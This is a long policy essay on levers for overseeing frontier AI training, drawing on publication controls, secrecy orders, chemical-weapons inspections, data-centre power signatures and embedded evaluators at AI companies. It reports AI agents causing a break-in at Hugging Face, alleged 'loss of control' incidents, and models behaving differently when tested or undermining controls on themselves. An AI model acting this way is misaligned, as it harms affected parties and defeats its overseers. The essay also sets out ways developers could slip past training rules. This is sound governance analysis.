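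In 2011 two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its own to *Nature*.

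In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The journals held the papers back during the debate. The editors of *Science* wanted a system for giving the missing details to scientists with a good reason to see them, but the government never set one up. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published in full that spring and summer.

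The Dutch government had a legal power that the journals lacked. It treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology, so Fouchier needed a licence. He applied under protest and received it in April.

By the time the journals saw the papers, the viruses already existed in two laboratories, and Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta. Refusing to publish could have limited who repeated the experiments, but it could not have prevented an accident in Rotterdam or Wisconsin. The editors who required trial registration had more influence because they announced their condition before the trials began. Journals could likewise refuse papers on dangerous germs unless an outside body had approved the experiments in advance, though this would not bind a company that never meant to publish.

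### Patents and secrecy orders

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for about 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. The ban removes one commercial reason to design bombs, but it doesn't prohibit using the invention. Controls on uranium and plutonium do far more to keep companies from making bombs. The act also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material to report it to the government within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it.

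The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions of every kind. The patent office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to the armed forces and other agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2025). The order forbids the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention to disclose it. The penalty is up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the inventor can also lose the right to a patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

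The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's figures:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The patent attorney Hansen writes in *Your patent sucks* (2026) that 6,543 secrecy orders are now in force and that private inventors received 18 in fiscal 2025. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of only about 50 new orders a year out of 600,000 applications. That was roughly right in 2020, but by 2024 the number had grown eightfold to 356, with most requested by the Navy and Air Force. That is still only about one order for every 1,700 applications.

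*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how little a private inventor can find out or do about a secrecy order. The list of sensitive subjects is secret. The last version the government released in readable form, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can ask for compensation, but a House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

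Secrecy orders are also easy to avoid, because the review starts only when someone applies for a patent. Nestor points out that American law lets inventors publish before they apply and still get a patent, and that a reform in force since 2013 widened this allowance. The paper may therefore be public before officials see the application. An inventor who keeps a method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent avoids the review entirely.

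The Atomic Energy Act avoids this gap for nuclear information. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, without an official having to classify it, no matter who discovered it or who funded the research.

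The government has applied this rule to private companies. In the early 1970s KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, had to reach an agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission before it could spend its own money on producing fusion energy with lasers. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a uranium enrichment method that Silex, an Australian company, had developed privately.

### What AI developers publish and patent

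In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. Leading developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing papers it considered strategically important. Stanford researchers scored developers' transparency at an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed the questions between the two years.

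Patents matter even less to these companies. Google holds a patent on the transformer, but its rivals built their products on the design and Google is not known to have sued them over it. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce because infringement happens inside a competitor's data centre and may leave no sign in the finished model. Applying for one would also reveal the method to competitors, since the patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months.

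Drug companies need journals to make their trials credible, because doctors can't judge a drug by using it. Frontier developers depend less on journals, since they sell subscriptions and paid access to customers who can try the model themselves. When OpenAI wanted mathematicians to see what its unreleased model could do, it published 722 manuscripts itself.

Many AI researchers come from universities and still want credit for their work, so a developer that bans papers may lose them. Some Chinese developers also publish more than their American rivals. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and the company added details about training data and safety in response to reviewers. But DeepSeek had made R1 available for anyone to download that January, so the reviewers could improve only the public account of it.

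### Conferences and sites that host models

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, has asked authors since 2020 to discuss the possible harms of their work. Conferences could copy the medical editors and refuse papers about any large model whose developer had not declared the training run before it began. Developers could do this easily, and those who want conference papers might comply. But OpenAI did not submit its GPT-4 report to a conference, and no organiser could have made it. Authors also commonly post their papers online before submitting them, so a rejected paper is often already public.

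Developers who release open weights need hosting sites more than they need journals or patents, because the sites give them an easy way to reach users. In 2022 the largest site, Hugging Face, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive internet forum. A law could require such sites to accept a large model only with proof that a regulator had reviewed it.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the site would have to refuse a model before listing it. A fast office connection of one gigabit a second can download a trillion-parameter model in about four and a half hours. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies stayed in circulation.

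Users can also move to another site. In 2025 Civitai, which hosts image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Alibaba runs a large hosting site in China, outside the reach of American or European law. Some developers don't need a host, and the French company Mistral released a leading model in December 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network.

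| Question | Journals and drug trials | AI papers and patents | Sites that host open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the research need the thing? | No, but sales depend heavily on it | No | No, only distribution does |
| Do few hands hold it? | A small group of leading journals | Many conferences, and anyone can post online | A few large sites, at least one in China |
| Can a breach be seen? | Yes, the paper lacks a registration number | Only if the developer submits a paper | Yes, the listing is public |
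| Can the holder refuse, and will it? | Yes, and the editors agreed to | Conferences can, but have little reason to | Yes, and some have |
| Can the researcher find a substitute? | Lesser journals, which persuade fewer doctors | The company's own website | Another site or file sharing |

None of these gatekeepers can stop a training run. Hosting sites are still worth including in a rule on open weights, because they can keep a dangerous model away from casual users and deprive its developer of most of the audience.

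### Could the law restrict AI research?

Congress could try to restrict AI research as the Atomic Energy Act restricts bomb designs, making it a crime to publish a dangerous training method. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would allow this. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development. The institute describes the paper as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

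They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. No agency has the power to classify privately produced AI research, and the Supreme Court has held since 2022 that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. They think the Defense Production Act would not be enough, because its purpose is to secure supplies for defence, not to suppress information.

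Any such law would then have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher's test, drawn from that case, is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

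The government has once persuaded a court to stop publication of born-secret information. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article, based on unclassified sources, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, reasoning that some information is destructive enough to endanger life itself, and freedom of speech with it. The government dropped the case months later, after a Madison newspaper published a letter containing similar information. No higher court ruled on the question, so the case is weak support for a new law on AI.

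Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated any destruction comparable to the bomb's. The government could now point to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI's agents caused that harm, not a publication. A paper on a better way to train models hurts nobody until someone with thousands of chips uses it, so the damage is hard to call immediate. *The Progressive* lost even though it could have made a similar argument, since a reader would still have needed plutonium, but the judge in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

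The First Amendment may restrict rules on AI weights much less than rules on training algorithms. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which only a machine can use. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption software. The case is weak support for their view of weights, because the appeals court expressly declined to decide whether machine-readable code was protected, and it later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

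A 2001 ruling is more useful to a government that wants to regulate hosting sites. A federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code can be speech, but still barred a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The program remained easy to find elsewhere.

Licences for releasing a model should also be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research. According to Mark and Scher, even if a court treated release as speech, a licence could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The 30-day limit in the proposed American AI Security Act would help make decisions prompt. Mark and Scher also argue that the government could rely on future harms, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation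 without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

A limit on the size of a training run is even further from a restriction on speech, since it restricts how a company uses its chips, not what it may publish. A developer could argue that training is a step towards producing speech, as buying paper is for a newspaper. No American court has ruled on that argument.

Secrecy would also be much harder to maintain for AI than for bombs. The Atomic Energy Act combines secrecy with control of plutonium and enriched uranium, so a leaked design does not give anyone a weapon. Developers in other countries already publish their training methods, and an American law would not stop them. A secrecy law would also make it harder for outside scientists to learn what a company was doing and warn about it. Unless the law required a licence to use a secret method as well as to share it, OpenAI or Google could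 keep training with any method it had discovered, as long as it told nobody.

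## Inspected premises, and data centres

A company that must let inspectors into its buildings cannot keep its work entirely secret, even if it publishes and sells nothing. In Britain, for instance, nobody, whether at a drug company or a university, may experiment on animals outside an establishment licensed by the Home Office. Inspection is harder in an industry like chemical manufacturing, which has thousands of plants, most of them used for harmless work and containing trade secrets. International inspectors have been visiting chemical plants since 1997.

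### What chemical plants must declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, bans chemical weapons and set up an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its drafters could not simply ban the ingredients, because some have civilian uses. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics, and thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in one step, is used in inks and dyes. The convention therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a peaceful purpose and has a type and amount that fit that purpose.

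The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI chips than the rules on plague and anthrax, because phosgene, like a chip, has mostly lawful uses. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets yearly quantities for each to determine which plants to inspect.

| Chemicals | Examples | A plant must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Notice and longest visit |
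|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams, for medical and research laboratories | Any declared facility | Varies by site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level | 48 hours, 4 days |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 5 days, 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 5 days, 24 hours |

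A plant that exceeds a threshold declares to its government what it made and what it expects to make, and the government passes the figures to the OPCW. The OPCW then picks sites to visit, partly by risk and partly at random. The plant's staff brief the inspectors, who tour the site, compare the records with the declaration, and sometimes take samples. The inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, but they do not judge whether the plant is well run.

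These quantities vary with the danger, unlike the compute thresholds in the laws on AI training. A plant making the incapacitating drug BZ must declare it at one kilogram, while a plant making phosgene need not declare it until 30 tonnes.

### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would pass their production methods to competitors. The convention therefore provides for managed access, which lets the host hide commercially sensitive material as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show in some other way that the hidden part isn't used for anything prohibited. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a random share of the rooms to inspect instead of seeing them all.

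Inspectors can also run their analyser in a "blinded" mode, in which software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. They can see whether the sample contains a nerve agent ingredient without learning the plant's own recipe.

American chemical makers helped design these rules, and their trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. They also had a commercial motive, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined it. The association estimated that up to $600 million a year in sales was at risk.

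Member countries pay for industry inspections through their annual contributions, so a plant owner does not choose the inspectors or set their fee. A government may reject individual inspectors in advance, but not once they are on their way.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses chip exports, collects the declarations and escorts the inspectors. A company can turn them away until a judge issues a warrant, because the Constitution protects business premises from most warrantless searches. The Supreme Court applied that protection to workplace safety inspections in 1978. The 1998 act that put the convention into American law set a fine of up to $25,000 for refusing an inspection. That would mean little to a large company, but a company that defies a warrant is also in contempt of court. The president may block an inspection on national security grounds.

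### What the inspectors have missed

Before the pandemic the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and it has done well over 4,000 since 1997. About 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so the average site can expect a visit about once in 20 years. Sites in large countries can expect fewer visits. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals together, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. Inspectors could take 50 years to visit every site in a country with 1,000 of them.

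No industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. Declared plants are probably almost all clean, since a government that makes chemical weapons has little reason to do so at a plant it has put on a list. The known failures happened elsewhere:

- Libya declared its stocks in 2004. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government found several hundred shells and bombs filled with mustard gas that he had kept back.
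- In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. The following March, a nerve agent of the Novichok family, developed in the Soviet Union, poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The convention's schedules did not list these agents until 2020.
- Syria joined in 2013 with a declaration full of gaps. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Chlorine is on no schedule.

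The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. In nearly 30 years no country has asked for one, partly because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing and could expect a similar demand in return.

Inspectors would have less trouble finding large data centres used for AI than secret laboratories, which can fit in a house.

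### A training run seen from outside

A server with eight H100 chips draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. Cooling and electrical losses at an efficient site add roughly a tenth, which brings the total to 1.4 kilowatts. The 32,000 H100s that would perform $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days therefore need

$$32{,}000 \times 1.4 \text{ kW} \approx 45 \text{ MW},$$

which is the average consumption of about 37,000 American homes. Blackwell chips come in racks of 72 that draw about 132 kilowatts, or 2 kilowatts a chip with the same overhead. Each draws more power than an H100 but does more work with it.

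| Training run | Power with H100s | Power with Blackwells |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days | 45 MW | 26 MW |
| $10^{26}$ operations in 180 days | 23 MW | 13 MW |
| $10^{26}$ operations in 365 days | 11 MW | 6.5 MW |
| $10^{25}$ operations in 90 days | 4.5 MW | 2.6 MW |

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The 45-megawatt run would use less than a twentieth of that power. If Colossus 2 held only Blackwell chips and they all ran one job at 40% of peak speed, the job would pass $10^{26}$ operations in about two and a half days.

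Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity well. Satellite images show the chillers and cooling towers, and analysts who know the models of these machines can work out how much heat the equipment removes. Grid connection applications give the expected load, and air-quality permits list the backup generators.

Outsiders can sometimes see whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, flew a thermal camera over xAI's first data centre in Memphis. The company had applied for a permit for 15 gas turbines, but the pictures showed 33 giving off heat.

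Electricity meters show more, although normally only the site and its utility see the readings. In pretraining, thousands of chips work and pause in step. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 models, these pauses could change the data centre's power consumption by tens of megawatts in an instant. Serving customers produces a smoother load. But sudden swings strain the grid, so operators now absorb them with batteries or run unneeded calculations on waiting chips. These measures would also remove the evidence for a regulator that relied on the swings to detect training.

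None of this shows what the chips compute. A single training run can also span several buildings, as Google reported for its first Gemini models, so a modest site may be part of a very large project.

### What an inspector could check inside

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, read the electricity meter, and compare both with the operator's log of jobs. A version of the blinded analyser would help keep the operator's code and data secret. Software on the operator's own machines could read the job records and report only whether any run had crossed the legal threshold.

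The main difference from chemistry is that computation leaves no residue. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop before letting nuclear inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. A data centre operator given five days' notice could stop a job and delete its logs.

Inspectors would therefore need records that the operator cannot rewrite. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a full account of how it trained the model, and an inspector could check that the training described would produce those snapshots.

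If chips kept such records, inspectors would have to examine surprisingly few of them. Suppose a hidden run uses a fraction $f$ of a site's chips, and the inspectors pick $n$ at random. Their chance of finding at least one that took part is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If a training run uses a tenth of the chips, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one chip from the run. If it uses a hundredth, inspectors need to sample about 300 for a similar chance. Most chips now in data centres do not keep the records inspectors would need, and their owners would have to agree, or be made, to install new software or hardware.

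The number of visits should be manageable. If 300 sites worldwide were large enough to inspect, a programme the size of the OPCW's could visit four in five of them every year. Protecting companies' secrets would be harder than in the chemical industry, because a frontier model's weights fit on a portable drive. Inspectors would therefore have to work on the company's premises and take out only their conclusions.

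### Powers that already stop data centres

Governments already refuse permission for data centres, for reasons unrelated to AI models. Under a 2025 law in Texas, new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more must let the utility disconnect them when the grid is in danger, and the state has since paused approvals for large new connections. In November 2026 American voters passed more than 40 local and state ballot measures to restrict data centres. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

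Congress has focused on electricity costs. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill telling state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). On 9 November the Senate advanced a broader permitting bill with protections for ratepayers, and in December President Trump signed a law on grid costs.

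The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in June, is the proposal closest to a declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would require every AI facility, or connected group of facilities, above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. Legislators could add two items to the reports, the number of chips and the size of the largest training run.

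But 50 megawatts is too high for that purpose. A site just under that threshold could hold about 25,000 Blackwells, enough to perform $10^{26}$ operations in 47 days. The deadlines would also have to change, since under the bill the EPA could not fine an operator until its report was six months late. By then, the operator could have finished three runs of that size.

A utility's power to refuse a connection looks stronger than a reporting duty, because every large site needs electricity and normally only one company owns the wires in a given place. A state could bar utilities from connecting a data centre until its owner agreed to declare its training runs and admit inspectors. A developer could respond by moving to another state or by burning gas on site, as xAI did in Memphis while it waited for more grid power. The power to refuse also mostly disappears once a site is connected, because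 cutting off a working data centre would stop the training run and everything else running there, which might include a hospital's records system.

Officials can stretch a power well beyond its intended purpose, as they did with nuclear reactors. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, declared that Long Island could not be evacuated safely in an accident and refused to help with emergency planning. The Shoreham reactor there was finished at a cost of more than $5 billion but never entered commercial service. Also in 1983, the Supreme Court let California ban new reactors because the state's reason was the cost of storing waste. The Court indicated that a state ban based on radiation safety would have been unlawful, because that was a federal matter.

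A similar division could arise for AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, wants it to prevent a patchwork of state rules. If Congress gives the federal government sole authority over model safety, a state would have strong legal grounds to stop a data centre over water or noise, but would probably lose in court if it stopped one over a dangerous model. Lau and colleagues report that a reworked version of the bill would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

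Using local permits this way would also damage the permit system. Planning boards can judge noise and water use in public, with evidence that residents understand, but they have no means of judging a model, and the evidence about it would often be secret. Developers that now publish environmental figures would have a reason to claim that those figures reveal their training plans. A town that wants no data centres could use AI safety as a pretext, and courts would then examine the decisions of towns with better reasons more closely.

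### Evaluators inside AI companies

The closest thing to inspection of AI training today happens at the company's invitation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing from outside is not enough. Evaluators often received a model in its final form, shortly before release. Like a release review, testing at that stage comes too late to catch harm from internal use, and it tells evaluators little about the company's own monitoring. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

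On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord asks for controls at four levels. A company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The Accord covers training as well as release, unlike any of the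 American release reviews.

The Accord creates no legal duty, however. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing, as of October, that gave it a role in enforcing the Accord.

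CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed some dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim to" have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. A company could meet the auditor requirement by hiring any firm, for work of any depth.

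**METR at Anthropic.** METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the deepest access so far. Six of its staff have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share details when a risk justifies doing so.

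METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object if it thinks a redaction goes too far. This is a kind of managed access, and it improves on the previous arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it.

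Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

**OpenAI's four assessors.** In November OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on narrower terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining the company's internal tests for problems such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

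OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

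That last right matters because readers can at least see where the evidence stops. But the rule on conversations is a serious weakness. Inspectors need sources like an engineer who tells an evaluator about a skipped test, and OpenAI has a say in both which engineers the evaluator talks to and whether the public learns what they said.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four firms credible but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

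### Who pays, and who can be refused

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to models. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test Anthropic's models. When it announced this, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The Accord's auditors will also have the company they examine as their client.

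Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating American nuclear plant, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The operators pay for the inspectors through fees to the commission, but the commission chooses them.

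| | Chemical plants | American nuclear plants | METR at Anthropic | Accord auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors? | The OPCW, though a country can reject individuals in advance | The commission | Anthropic | The company |
| Who pays? | Member countries | Operators, through fees to the commission | METR, with free model access from Anthropic | The company |
| What can the host hide? | Trade secrets, if it proves its innocence another way | Nothing that bears on safety | Customer data, legal advice, model design | Whatever the contract allows |
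| What follows a refusal? | In the US, a warrant and a fine | A breach of the licence, and possibly closure | No penalty, but METR can object publicly to redactions | Nothing in the Accord |

A similar fee for AI would be small compared with the cost of training. Ten resident evaluators at $500,000 a year each would cost each developer $5 million a year, while the chip time for one 90-day run of $10^{26}$ operations on H100s costs about $140 million.

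The two AI columns are weakest on refusal. An evaluator that a company shuts out can still test the company's released models, but only as finished products. METR has tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen this way, without their makers' involvement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force. But it would be hard to build such a case on a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting.

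A court can force a company to hand over records. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and what he described as some 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to demand documents under a judge's supervision, including ones that OpenAI may keep from Apollo. This power is available only after harm has occurred and is limited to matters relevant to the lawsuit.

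Some proposals would make access compulsory. On 30 November Amodei called for legislation that would place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies and require risk assessments before they train or internally deploy advanced models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Eleven days earlier, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. (A separate proposal by Senator Mark Warner has the same short name.)

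The House bill would bring outside evaluation under federal law, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The sponsors are still taking advice on the text. If the bill gives government evaluators a right of entry, it will face the same constitutional limit as chemical inspections. The Supreme Court has exempted only a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, from the warrant requirement, and AI development is unlikely to qualify soon. Congress could add a quick warrant procedure, as it did for chemical plants in 1998. It could also make inspection a condition of a licence to run a large data centre, so that a developer that refused entry to evaluators would lose the right to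 operate the building.

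## Writing a training rule that combines the levers

A licence for large data centres would bring inspectors into the buildings where developers train their models. It would have less effect on developers that rent chips in someone else's building, and none on models that have already left the data centre. Each lever works at only some stages of an AI project, so anyone drafting a rule has to consider every stage.

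### One run, from purchase to release

Larkfield, an invented American company, has raised $2 billion, earned $80 million last year and spends $600 million a year on research. It wants to train one model with slightly more than $10^{26}$ operations, which takes about 12,900 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 90 days. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, the run costs about $111 million. Buying the chips would cost about $450 million.

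Larkfield orders the chips in January. Nvidia and the server maker know the size of the order, but no American law requires them to tell anyone. By summer Larkfield has found a site with 26 megawatts of power. The utility and the planning board learn about the cooling and the generators, but neither asks what the chips will compute.

Training starts in September. The run passes $10^{25}$ operations on the ninth day and $10^{26}$ on about the ninetieth. If Larkfield plans to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the European Commission, but it doesn't have to notify any American authority. From December its staff use the finished model to write code and plan the next one. California and New York require reports on internal use only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so Larkfield files none. In March, after three months of internal use, it releases the model and publishes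 the transparency report that both states require.

| Stage | Who can see it | Who can refuse | If Larkfield rents | If it owns the site | If it never releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Nvidia, the server maker | The seller, if a law told it to | The seller deals with the cloud provider, not Larkfield | The seller can refuse this order, but not recall old chips | No change |
| Hosting | The landlord or provider, the utility, the planning board | All of them | The provider can refuse at any time | The utility and planning board, mostly before the site opens | No change |
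| Training | Staff, and any evaluators inside | The provider | The provider can count chip-hours and cut them off | Inspectors, if a law lets them in | No change |
| Internal use | Staff, and any evaluators inside | Nobody, without an emergency order | The provider can see activity but not its purpose | Only people inside know | This is where any harm would start |
| Release | Everyone | A regulator, and sites that host weights | The provider can also stop serving the model | The regulator alone, for a paid service | Nobody has anything to refuse |

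If Larkfield owns its site and never releases the model, the only outsiders who can refuse Larkfield something it needs are the chip seller, the utility and the planning board. Their power is greatest before training begins, so the rule has to use their refusals early and rely on records, inspectors and staff afterwards.

An easy way to do the early part is to copy the medical journals, which refused papers on trials that had no registration number. Congress could require anyone who buys or rents more than a set amount of computing power to register, and forbid sellers and cloud providers to supply a large customer without a number, which a sales clerk can check. If the limit were 3,000 Blackwells, a company just below it would need more than a year to do Larkfield's run. Sellers would also have to report quantities to the registry. Otherwise Larkfield could avoid registering by ordering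 2,600 from each of five resellers.

Blocking construction of new data centres is a blunter choice. A bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would do this until Congress passes a law on the dangers of AI. But Larkfield could still rent chips in a data centre that is already open.

### What starts the duty

The drafter must first decide whom the rule covers. Existing laws base coverage on the number of operations, and recent bills add computing costs, revenue or dangerous abilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes basing it on the company's spending instead.

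| Trigger | Example | Does it cover Larkfield's run? | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | More than $10^{26}$, in California and New York | Yes, narrowly | Train slightly less, then let the model reason for longer |
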